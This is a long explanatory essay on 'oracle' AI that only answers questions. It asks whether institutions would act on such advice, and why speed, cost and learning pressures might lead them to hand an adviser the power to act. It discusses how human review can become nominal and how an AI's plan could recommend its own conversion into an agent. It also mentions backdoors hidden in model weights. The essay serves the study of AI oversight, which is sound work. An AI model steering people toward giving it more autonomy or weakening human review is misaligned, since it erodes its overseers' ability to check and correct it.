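# Whether advice from an oracle AI would be acted on, and whether the AI would stay an adviser

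## What an oracle AI is and what its safety depends on

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that answers questions and takes no other action. People decide what to do with the answers. Researchers who fear the damage that very capable AI could do have proposed the oracle as a safer way to use it, since a system that only answers cannot by itself move money or launch anything.

Much of the writing on oracles is about whether engineers could build one and whether its answers would be honest. Even if they could build an honest oracle, the proposal would still depend on whether people and institutions act on its advice and whether they keep it in the role of adviser. An oracle does little good if nobody acts on its advice, and it is no longer an oracle once its owners let it carry out that advice itself.

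### Oracle, tool and agent

A health ministry facing an outbreak of an unfamiliar respiratory disease could use a very capable AI as an oracle. Officials would type in questions, such as how many hospital beds the capital will need next month if schools stay open, or whether the first vaccine doses should go to nurses or to people over seventy. The system would answer, and nothing else would happen until an official acted.

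A tool AI computes and displays options for a person to use or discard. For the ministry, it might rank school closures against travel limits, show projected cases and costs for each, and let officials change the assumptions to see updated results. The term is broader than "oracle" because it also covers tools that people don't question in words, such as a map or a dashboard.

An agent is an AI system that carries out actions towards a goal without a person performing each step. An agent with the goal of keeping deaths low would order the vaccine, reroute the ambulances and send closure notices to head teachers. All three definitions are based on what the system does. They don't specify what happens inside it, which the people who developed the idea disagreed about.

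### Where the proposal came from

Pablo's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. By August 2008, people were suggesting it often enough to frustrate Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on making advanced AI safe. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), he argued that a machine that only answers questions would still need goals. He reasoned that right answers to a hard question are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so finding one takes a powerful search. The search has to choose what to learn and how to reason, so the system needs at least the goal of answering, and that goal leads to others, such as acquiring information and improving its own code.

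Yudkowsky also objected that people already have trouble controlling the technologies they are clever enough to invent, and an oracle would give them powers that none of them could have invented. He did not call an oracle impossible. In the comments under the essay, he wrote that Bostrom's interest led him to reconsider the idea every year or so and ask how much safety it would add. Another commenter raised the more practical objection that an AI that only advises is slow because it has to wait for humans, so somebody with a different strategy may get there first.

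*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. It examines various methods of controlling one and finds considerable difficulties even with so narrow a design. Arbital's *Oracle* notes that people often assume an oracle is also "boxed", meaning that its builders have cut it off from the outside world. Boxing restrains the AI but does not affect what readers do with its answers.

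In May of the same year Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. In one part, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he accused the institute of neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Google Maps does not drive the car, and Karnofsky saw no reason why it would try to trick anyone. He thought that nearly all existing software worked this way or easily could, and that very capable AI could too. He also distinguished this kind of tool from an oracle, which he thought other writers imagined as an agent trapped in a box.

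In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. For the ministry, P might be lives saved, D the hospital returns and A a schedule of school closures. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, its probable intermediate effects and which other actions scored well.

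So a single step separates a tool from an agent. Karnofsky found this reassuring, because programmers who can isolate that step can decline to write it. But the owner of a tool can add the step later, which is equally a reason for concern. Karnofsky himself suggested that developers might let a tool skip particular steps of human review once those steps had clearly worked as intended, though he was writing only about how a tool gathers data. According to the LessWrong entry *Tool AI*, Yudkowsky replied that tools raised much the same problems of specification and safety as agents, and that few leading thinkers on advanced AI had proposed them.

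Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles and tools with two kinds of agent, the genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next, and the sovereign, which independently pursues aims that may be long-term. Katja Grace summarised the chapter for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). Bostrom argues that each type could more or less imitate the others, and that how they rank in safety is less obvious than it seems. An oracle that works as intended could still give its operator immense and perhaps illegitimate power. The essayist Gwern later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users will prefer agents anyway.

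### The person who can refuse

Whatever their authors believed about the inside of the machine, proposals of this kind count on the same safeguard: between the answer and the action stands a person who can refuse. If the oracle recommends sealing off a city, and the chief medical officer sees that the plan would leave dialysis patients without care, the city stays open. A bad plan goes nowhere until somebody carries it out. (Answers do have some effects of their own. A published forecast of shortages can empty the pharmacies, and Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, discuss this sort of influence in connection with Scientist AI, their own design for an AI that does not act.)

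The safeguard is usually called a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes it from two looser arrangements. A human on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself and intervenes in exceptional cases. A human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance, which works at large scale but is slow to reveal harm to individuals. An oracle puts a person in the loop for every action, even trivial ones. Medicine has a similar rule on paper. Under the World Health Organization's principle of human autonomy, "the final decision should remain with humans", as *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) reports.

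The right to refuse an oracle's advice does little to protect people who cannot see a reason to refuse. Grace examined this problem for a genie that describes its plan before acting, and the reasoning also applies to an oracle. A short description cannot cover all of a plan's consequences, so the system has to select which ones to mention. If it has a mistaken picture of what people value, it cannot identify the details they would object to. A preview therefore helps mainly when the system has identified a feature of the plan that might matter to people but cannot determine whether they would object.

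Suppose the ministry's plan moves nurses from measles vaccination to the outbreak wards, and the summary leaves this out. When the minister approves the plan, she has formally been in control throughout, but she never had the chance to object to moving the nurses, and children will die of measles next year as a result.

Checking also takes skill that has to be maintained. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* argues that hospitals have to preserve the expertise of pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, even as AI reads more of the samples, because nobody can meaningfully oversee work they no longer know how to do.

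### Four things that can happen to an answer

The oracle might recommend that the ministry close schools in two cities for three weeks, vaccinate bus drivers early, and publish case counts by district every day.

The ministry may ignore the answer. Uptake is the extent to which advice changes what the recipient does, and it is zero if the report goes into a drawer or if the minister praises it at a press conference and changes nothing. Trust predicts uptake imperfectly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that trust guides the intention to rely on a system, while actual reliance also depends on factors such as saving time and reducing workload. A tired official, for example, may follow advice she half doubts because it saves her time.

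The ministry may follow only part of the answer, publishing the counts because that is easy but keeping schools open because closing them would infuriate parents. This is selective uptake, which means following the advice that is easy, convenient or already believed and dropping the rest. A ministry can also have a good reason to drop part of an answer. A person's decision to depart from what a decision aid recommends is called an override, whether or not the departure is justified. Overrides are a safeguard against bad recommendations, but overriding a good one may lead to deaths.

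The ministry may check the answer and then follow it. Its epidemiologists rerun the projection with their own model and ask how many nurses will have to stay home with their children if the schools close. Once they are satisfied that the plan is sound, the ministry closes the schools.

Or the ministry may follow the answer without checking it. An official signs because the system has been right before and forty other papers are waiting, so her approval is nominal and the system in effect decides. Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, shows how ordinary this is. The software only gives directions, but countless drivers follow them, many blindly, and Gwern observes that enough do so to change the traffic. This is harmless for most journeys, but that has little to do with the driver's power to refuse.

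Automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice despite available signs that it is wrong, is behind many unchecked approvals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence from aviation and task monitoring for this habit and for a passive form of it, in which users overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. One way to measure the bias is to record a person's judgement before showing them the machine's, then count how often a wrong output overturns a correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes this method from an earlier review. In the ministry, the count would include an epidemiologist who rightly suspects the water supply but drops the idea when the oracle blames crowded buses.

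The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, but awareness alone does not give overseers the time or knowledge to check the systems' output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size and persistence of this bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people have to account for their decisions. Institutions can therefore raise or lower the risk that human approval is only nominal.

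Outsiders will find it hard to tell these outcomes apart. A ministry that studied a recommendation and rejected it for good reason may leave the same record as one that never read it. A signature looks the same whether or not anyone checked the advice, so over-reliance can create what *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) calls a "misleading appearance of robust human oversight".

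### The two-sided worry

These possibilities suggest that an oracle might fail in two ways. If people ignore its advice, it achieves little, and those who want results have a reason to let the AI act. If people always follow its advice, their approval is only a formality and the oracle acts through them. Research on automation has long recognised both errors. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named them disuse and misuse, and treated them as opposite failures.

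Suppose, with invented numbers, that the oracle gives the ministry 100 recommendations in a year, of which 95 are sound and five would do serious harm. A ministry that follows ten at random gets nine or ten good measures and, on average, half a harmful one, but it misses most of the sound advice. A ministry that approves everything gets all 95 good measures and all five harmful ones, just as if it had let an equally capable agent carry them out. If the ministry's checks stop four of the five harmful recommendations and wrongly block ten of the sound ones, it gets 85 good measures and one harmful one. Proposals to rely on an oracle need something like this last case, in which people often act on the advice but also check it properly.

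Either half of this worry could turn out to be false. The first half assumes that neglect of the oracle's advice leads to delegation, in which people give the oracle authority to act instead of asking it for a recommendation. But a minister who ignores an oracle has no obvious motive to put it in charge. The pressure would more likely come from others, such as hospital directors who have seen good advice ignored, or a neighbouring country that moves faster.

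A high rate of agreement is weak evidence for the second half, because a careful ministry with a good oracle would also follow most of its recommendations. A better test is whether anyone stops the five bad recommendations.

Even a ministry that checks an oracle's advice carefully at first may not keep doing so. Gwern expects that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they will check its answers before acting on them. If so, an oracle's good record would itself weaken the safeguard of human checking, and careful checking in the first year would be little evidence of careful checking in the tenth.

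The evidence comes from theory, controlled experiments, field studies and official records, decision aids in daily use, usage data from AI products, and the histories of institutions that had to choose between advice and automated action. No single kind is enough. Experiments can show when people follow a wrong answer, but most are short and have low stakes. Records of real institutions cover years of serious decisions but rarely show whether anyone checked the advice.

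## Arguments about whether much better advice would be followed

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for his detailed scenarios of life with superhuman AI, argued in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that governments would act on much better advice. Older research on organisations gives reasons to doubt this, because firms and governments already leave much good information unused.

### Shulman's case

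Shulman's argument starts with a public track record. Developers could train a model on text that ends in 2021, ask it what happened in 2022 and 2023, and score its answers. A minister who saw good scores year after year would have reason to trust the system without understanding how it works.

A good record may not be enough to make people follow an AI's advice, because they may suspect that it favors the company that built it. Shulman imagines a government that asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets a recommendation that suits OpenAI. Rival groups therefore need AIs that they themselves trust. Computer scientists on the left and the right could each train a model to predict events accurately, then examine the network to check that its answers match what it internally represents as true. Agreement between models from hostile camps would be evidence even for people who cannot follow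 the reasoning. Shulman compares this to geology, where scientists of every religion agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived, although their religions' creation stories conflict.

The advice would then become common knowledge. A newspaper that now quotes one interested party on each side could also report what the honest AIs conclude, and anyone could expose a misquotation by asking the AIs the same question.

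The last step concerns blame. The interview's published summary, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, compares officials with reporters. Editors fire a reporter who invents an interview, but one who selects convenient facts usually keeps the job, because nobody agrees on where the line is. Officials who decide badly have the same latitude today. If experience showed that following AI advice was wise, ignoring it would look like malpractice, or like "fabricating your balance sheet". Politicians who followed the advice could also cite it in their defence if things went wrong.

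Shulman's norm would lead officials to follow the oracle's advice more often, but it would also weaken the safeguard of having a person who can refuse. If voters will blame officials for departing from the advice and excuse them for following it, officials have little reason to look for the few recommendations that would do serious harm. The norm is therefore safe only if the advice is already very reliable when the norm takes hold.

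### The COVID-19 example

Shulman estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic did more than $10 trillion in damage, and thinks prevention would have been worth up to $100 billion a year. In his view, governments with advisers that everyone trusted could have confirmed which programmes were worth the money.

When the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan, local officials may have wanted to keep the news quiet to protect their careers. An honest AI adviser would have told them to report the cases, and they could have cited that advice if their superiors were angry. National leaders could have asked their own AI systems how much an uncontrolled outbreak would damage the party.

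In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its test for the COVID-19 virus and meanwhile prevented others from testing. Shulman thinks an AI adviser that the president trusted could have shown him how the delay threatened his re-election, giving him a strong reason to overrule the agency. He thinks it would also have recommended spending perhaps ten times as much on Operation Warp Speed, the programme that paid for mass production of vaccines in advance, and pushed for challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. It would also have pointed out each time a committee delayed a decision by three days because of a weekend.

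Shulman's account cannot be checked, and part of it counts against his argument. He acknowledges that experts knew a large pandemic was likely and that many expected a coronavirus to cause it. Governments still spent too little on prevention, so warnings alone were not enough. Shulman responds that a trusted public estimate would make inaction blameworthy in a way that scattered expert warnings did not.

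Most of his examples also rely on a powerful person's self-interest. The president wanted a vaccine before the election, and a fast vaccine was good for the public too. The vaccine example is less informative about cases where good policy would make the leader lose the election.

### Objections in the interview

The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that some questions about society may be impossible to answer without experiments, no matter how clever the adviser is. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such things better than others, so there is a skill to improve on.

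Wiblin also doubted that a good track record would win people over, given what people have believed throughout history. Shulman thought it would be enough to begin with leaders, who want results and could use systems that their allies had built or audited. They could then change their own behaviour without first convincing everyone else.

Political parties compete for power, so an opposition party could ask its own AI how to delay a vaccine and embarrass the government. Shulman answered that such sabotage works mainly when voters blame the wrong people. He said the effect could be enormous if even 5% of voters asked an AI who was responsible and voted accordingly.

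That reply assumes voters want to know. Shulman accepts many people prefer news that flatters their side. He doubts they would buy a service that openly promised to lie to them, but they might buy one that offered to protect their faith or values. His best guess is that AI will greatly improve public understanding, though he thinks it could make things much worse.

He calls the ability to verify an AI's honesty a potentially "critical linchpin", and expects verification to be hardest early on. When one company or country is far ahead, the others cannot build an equally good system to check the advice of the leader's AI. The leader may refuse to share the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, because they are the source of its advantage. Even a rival that had the weights might miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a code word. Governments may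 therefore have to make some of their most important decisions about AI before they can trust an AI's advice on them.

### Information that nobody uses

Feldman and March (1981), in *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*, argued that organisations often don't use the information they have. If so, decision-makers don't simply lack good information. Feldman and March write that people in organisations "ask for reports and do not read them" and sometimes act before the information they requested arrives, in a passage quoted in Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012).

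Some of the reasons information goes unused are mundane. There is too much of it, much of it is irrelevant, and the people who collect it are often not the people who need it. Managers know that others will judge their decisions in hindsight, so they gather more than they can use. People with a stake in the decision also slant the information they supply, so sensible managers discount it.

Feldman and March's subtler explanation is that information symbolizes good decision-making. A thick report reassures everyone that competent people made the decision properly, whether or not the report affected it.

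If consulting an oracle becomes the mark of a responsible health ministry, a ministry can ask it about closing schools, file the answer and do what it had already planned. It can also reword the question until it gets an answer it likes. Shulman's norm would have to punish officials for ignoring the advice as well as for failing to ask, but outsiders can more easily see whether a ministry asked than whether it followed the advice. On the other hand, managers now have good reason to distrust slanted information, and an oracle would help with this problem if rivals could verify its honesty.

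Carol Weiss, who worked extensively with the US government on social research, described a wider range of uses in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). The table illustrates her seven uses with invented examples from the ministry.

| Weiss's model | What the ministry might do |
|---|---|
| Knowledge-driven: a discovery leads to development and then to use | Install a new air filter because the oracle has invented one |
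| Problem-solving: people agree on a goal and research helps them choose the means | Ask which vaccination order would save the most lives |
| Interactive: researchers are one group among many who pool what they know | Discuss the oracle's projection with nurses, aides and journalists |
| Political: people who have already taken sides use research as ammunition | Quote the one projection that supports the minister's promise |
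| Tactical: the existence of research is useful, whatever it finds | Deflect criticism by announcing that it has consulted the oracle |
| Enlightenment: ideas from research gradually change how people see an issue | Start to think of school closures as a staffing problem for hospitals |
| Intellectual enterprise: research and policy both follow the fashions of the time | Ask about whatever the public is worried about this year |

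The case for oracles mostly assumes the problem-solving model, in which officials ask a question and act on the answer. Weiss found that studies occasionally affect decisions directly, but those decisions are usually minor. She thought most social research influences policy through what she called "enlightenment". Conaway, in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, quotes an earlier article in which Weiss wrote that officials use research mainly "to orient themselves to problems".

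An oracle might therefore have a large influence that nobody could trace to any particular answer. But enlightenment is slow and spreads wrong ideas along with right ones, so it is a poor way to make urgent decisions, such as whether to close schools next week.

### Why firms drop prediction markets

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has tried to sell firms prediction markets as a way to get better forecasts from their own staff. Employees trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a product ships by June and nothing if it ships later, so a price of 54 cents implies a 54% chance that it ships by June. In Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), Hanson reported that firms usually believe him when he says these forecasts are cheap and more accurate, but they usually aren't interested.

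Hanson thinks managers use forecasts for more than predicting outcomes. A large project needs a coalition of supporters, and a late change in the forecast can break up the coalition. Staff may work hardest when they think a deadline is achievable but uncertain, so an accurate estimate can reduce their effort. When a project fails, its manager wants to say that nobody could have foreseen it. Hanson points out in *Heads In The Sand*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that this excuse works badly if a market has publicly recorded a high chance of failure.

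The history of these markets fits his account, but it also fits others. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021), a review of the evidence written for the AI lending company Upstart, lists more than two dozen large organisations that had tried the markets and finds that most used them only briefly. A market at Siemens correctly predicted that a software project would be late while the firm's planning tools still showed it could be on time. Hewlett-Packard's market beat the company's own sales forecasts, but it seems to have ended when the company stopped collaborating with outside academics. Google's market closed after its main advocates left, though the company later started another.

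Yagudin and colleagues were much more confident that firms drop prediction markets than about why they do. They took Hanson's explanation seriously but added more ordinary ones: the software was clumsy, few employees could forecast well, questions that would help with a real decision were hard to write, and a firm might not notice if its decisions became 20% better.

Firms buy machine-learning forecasts of sales and supplies, so accuracy alone does not deter them. Hanson could answer that a sales model doesn't show how many colleagues expect the boss's project to fail.

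In *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint*, Hanson (2007) proposed settling such disputes by listing the plausible theories, working out where their predictions differ, and comparing those predictions with actual cases. AI forecasts now make this comparison easier because they need no traders and little staff time. If inconvenience was the main problem, firms can be expected to start using them widely. If managers fear embarrassment, they will buy forecasts about their competitors and avoid forecasts about their own projects.

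Hanson thinks the resistance need not be permanent. In *Fail Faster*, on Overcoming Bias, he compares prediction markets to cost accounting. A manager who proposed cost accounting when no other firm did it would seem to be accusing somebody of theft, but now that every firm does it, a manager who opposed it would seem to have something to hide. This is close to Shulman's idea that ignoring good advice will come to look like malpractice. But Hanson's comparison also shows why the norm is hard to start, since the first firms to adopt the practice attract suspicion and benefit only once most others have adopted it too.

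### Three obstacles to uptake

Good advice may not be followed because the recipient cannot tell that it is good, does not want what it recommends, or cannot carry it out. Shulman mostly addresses people who cannot recognise good advice, while Hanson describes managers who recognise it but don't want what it recommends.

Better AI can help most when recipients cannot recognise good advice. It can build a long track record, answer follow-up questions and let rival systems check its conclusions. But the quality of the advice may not be enough to persuade officials, because the further a recommendation goes beyond what they can work out for themselves, the more they have to rely on the adviser's track record with similar questions.

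Better advice does less for people who don't want what it recommends. Sometimes they have misjudged their own interests, like the president in Shulman's example, and a good adviser can show them. The adviser may also find a plan that compensates those who would lose. But if a manager's project deserves to be cancelled, a more accurate forecast only gives the manager more reason to hide it. Making the advice public can help if somebody else is willing to pressure the manager.

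Some recipients believe the advice and want to follow it but lack the staff, money or legal authority to do so. An oracle can identify the committee causing a delay and draft an order to overrule it, but it cannot supply nurses or votes in parliament. Shulman expects AI to end the shortage of trusted experts who can put a leader's plans into practice. But AIs that did that work would be agents, so this part of his case is an argument for delegating work to AI rather than for using it as an adviser.

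Weiss lists the conditions that must coincide before a study directly affects a decision, and better AI would meet only some of them. An oracle could deliver clear findings on time and in a form that officials understand, but it could not guarantee that anyone has the authority to decide, that the dispute depends on information at all, or that the findings don't conflict with powerful interests.

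### AI forecasting as a test

Forecasting is a good test of whether people can recognise good advice from an AI, because anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time. That July, Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, had reported that Metaculus forecasters put the chance of this at only 15%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot combining a Google model with a news search came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup.

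Professional forecasters are still about level with the best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

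In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own test, which compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI was now close.

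So AI now has the public record that Shulman's argument requires, at least for questions about near-future events. But a health minister mostly needs conditional forecasts, such as how many people will need hospital beds if schools close and how many if they stay open. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top human forecasters on conditional questions.

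Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If governments tend to close schools when an outbreak is already severe, a forecaster may rightly expect more deaths where schools close, even though the closures save lives. A minister deciding whether to close schools needs to know how closing them would change the number of deaths. Nobody will see what would have happened under the option she rejects.

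Alexander describes one way to get around this problem. Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change a single decision and watch what follows. Shulman proposed the more general method of finding rules of reasoning that work on questions with known answers, then applying them to harder questions. Either method could give a minister some reason to trust the advice, though a less direct one than a record of correct answers to questions like hers.

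### Whether anyone with power acts on the forecasts

Traders already act on AI forecasts. One company founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. None of the three obstacles applies to a trader like this, who can see whether the forecasts make money, wants the profit and can place the bets himself.

Cost is no longer much of a reason for anyone else to go without forecasts. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast from the company FutureSearch and got it in five minutes, whereas a team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, now publishes AI forecasts alongside those of human experts in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). Publishing the forecasts doesn't mean that any official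 has acted on them.

Public examples of a government changing a decision because of an AI forecast are hard to find. In July, Alexander could only hope that parts of government would ask for such forecasts, and in November he still thought it was hard to convince politicians to take forecasts seriously. This is weak evidence against Shulman, because a few months is a short time for a government to adopt anything. Measured adoption rates for earlier kinds of advice are a better guide.

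Alexander himself discounted two AI forecasts, although he is about as sympathetic a recipient as an AI forecaster could have. He asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave chances of 1% and 2.2%. His own movement had recently put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He reports on Astral Codex Ten that he had an "uh oh" moment but carried on hoping, because he decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters do well.

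Alexander may have been right. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving, by the end of the year, a Millennium Problem (one of a set of mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes), and it did. A small chance of a very valuable treaty can also be worth pursuing. But people attached to a plan can usually find a reason why the forecast doesn't apply to it, and Alexander admitted that it was "a bad look".

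## Arguments about why an adviser would be given the power to act

A health ministry with a good oracle could gain a lot by letting it act, because decisions would no longer wait for officials and sound advice would no longer go unused. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that gains like these will lead people to replace most tool AIs with agents. Economists have long studied the similar choice of whether a boss should ask a better-informed subordinate for advice or let the subordinate decide.

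### Speed and cost

People usually want advice because it helps them get something else, as when a driver wants directions in order to arrive. An investor wants trading tips in order to profit, but a tip may expire within microseconds, before a person can act on it. Gwern concludes that an agent is usually worth more than a tool, and adds that requiring a person to approve each step becomes a bigger handicap as the machine gets faster.

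Suppose analysts at the ministry need nine hours to work out how to redeploy the capital's ambulances, and a senior official needs one hour to review their plan. The decision takes ten hours, so skipping the review would save only a tenth of the time. If an AI does the analysis 100 times faster, in a little over five minutes, the total falls to 1.09 hours, and the review takes up 92% of it. Removing the review would then make the decision about twelve times faster.

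The calculation is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. With f = 0.9 and s = 100, that is about 9.2 times. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make the whole job more than ten times faster while the official still took an hour. Gwern applies the law to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each trade, a firm that keeps the overseer can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, which is a severe disadvantage against a firm without one.

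The official also limits how many decisions the ministry can make. She can review eight plans in an eight-hour day, while the AI can produce almost 90. Hiring ten more officials would clear most of the backlog, but it would not make any single decision faster.

The ministry could speed up the review without abolishing it. An AI assistant's summaries might cut the official's review from an hour to ten minutes, and the whole decision to about 15 minutes, but she may miss whatever the summaries leave out. She could instead review only one plan in ten, but the system would then act on the other nine without review.

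Amdahl's law also implies that the pressure to remove people is weak when a decision takes much longer to carry out than to review. If the ministry is deciding whether to build a vaccine store, and construction takes 2,000 hours, dropping the one-hour review saves about 0.05% of the time. Review is a serious bottleneck only when decisions can be carried out quickly, as in trading, cyber-defence or ambulance dispatch.

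Gwern thinks people will eventually make the results worse as well as slower. His example is advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing team's human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Chess players found this out because every game has a clear result, but a ministry would find it much harder to tell whether its officials were improving the AI's plans or making them worse.

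According to *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, many cognitive tasks may still require humans, and these tasks would become bottlenecks across the economy, "thus raising the pressure to be further automated" (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The report estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, an analysis that costs $10,000 today would cost about $156 in three years. If a human review of it cost $200, the review would then cost more than the analysis. The report's forecasts leave out legal and regulatory constraints, which are among the most likely reasons for a human reviewer to stay.

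AI companies are already trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it, as *Aren't AIs just tools?* points out on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Learning by acting

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a learner that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of 1,000 temperature settings is the first to spoil a vaccine. A system needs roughly a thousand results to find the exact point if the settings are picked at random, but if it chooses its own tests, it can halve the remaining range each time and find the point in ten tests.

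AlphaGo, the Go program, is one of his real examples. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, because this let it explore positions that no human game contained.

Much of what Gwern counts as acting concerns the AI's own computation and training, such as deciding which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing and which examples to train on. An oracle could do all of this and still only answer questions. Developers can also train a system by letting it act in a simulation and then use it only as an adviser, just as the owner of a Go program can use it only to suggest moves. So this argument is stronger as a prediction about how developers will train AI than about what they will let it do afterwards.

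Questions that require data nobody has are more troubling. If the ministry wants to know whether a disease spreads in schools, an AI that can order swabs from particular classrooms will find out sooner than one that waits for officials to collect them. Ordering swabs seems harmless, so the ministry would probably allow it, and the oracle would then be an agent in a small way.

Gwern gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to only communicate, so it can always imitate a tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when it should stop acting, and operates long enough for the benefits of what it learns to make up for the losses from experimenting.

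Those assumptions leave out much of the danger. An agent learns that an action is harmful by trying it or by seeing what happened when someone else did, and a ministry cannot close hospitals at random to generate the data. In the proof, performance is also measured against the system's own goal. If its owner wants something slightly different, extra options can hurt the owner even when the agent uses them perfectly for its own goal. An agent that imitates a tool can also stop doing so later, so a ministry that never wants its AI to close a hospital is safer with a system that cannot close one.

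### When the best plan is to use the AI itself

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, gives a different reason why tools might turn into agents. He imagines asking a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the money, energy and influence available. A good plan puts each resource to its best use, and the AI is one of those resources. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This plan gets better as the AI gets smarter.

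The plan might turn the tool AI into an agent without making that explicit. Armstrong suggests that this could be a side effect of a complicated scheme. The plan could also get people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice, which he considers an indirect way of making it an agent.

The argument also holds if the oracle is honest. Suppose the ministry asks how to reduce deaths caused by slow ambulances. The oracle might answer that it would save 300 more lives a year by dispatching the ambulances itself than by instructing human dispatchers. If that is true, hiding it would be less honest.

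In the comments, a reader objected that an AI told to do one limited thing and stop would not turn itself into an agent, because that would mean not stopping. Armstrong answered that a tool told to suggest a plan and then stop could still suggest a plan that would turn it into an agent.

Armstrong's argument applies to systems that search through all the ways their owners could use what they have. Google Maps, which was raised as a counterexample because it never answers a request for directions by recommending something else, searches only through routes. The ministry could ask only for plans that its own staff would carry out, but it would lose whatever the excluded plans could have achieved. Armstrong called his example a toy setup and said that finding out how far it applies to the real world would be a much longer project.

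Another reader asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This could happen without any clever plan by the AI. The ministry might let the system book a meeting, then order swabs, then move one ambulance, without ever deciding to turn it into an agent.

### Advice from a biased adviser

Economists give a reason other than speed for giving an adviser the power to decide. An adviser whose aims differ slightly from the boss's tends to give vague advice, and the boss may lose more from the vagueness than from letting the adviser decide.

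The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission*, by Crawford and Sobel (1982). Suppose the ministry has to decide what share of hospital beds to reserve for outbreak patients. The share they will need, x, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the adviser knows it. The ministry wants to reserve exactly x, but the adviser is overcautious and wants to reserve x + b, where b is its bias. The ministry's loss is the square of its error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. Ottaviani (2000) used this version in *The Economics of Advice* to study financial advisers.

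If the ministry delegates the decision, the adviser always reserves x + b, and the ministry's loss is b². With b = 0.1, the adviser reserves ten percentage points too many beds, and the loss is 0.010.

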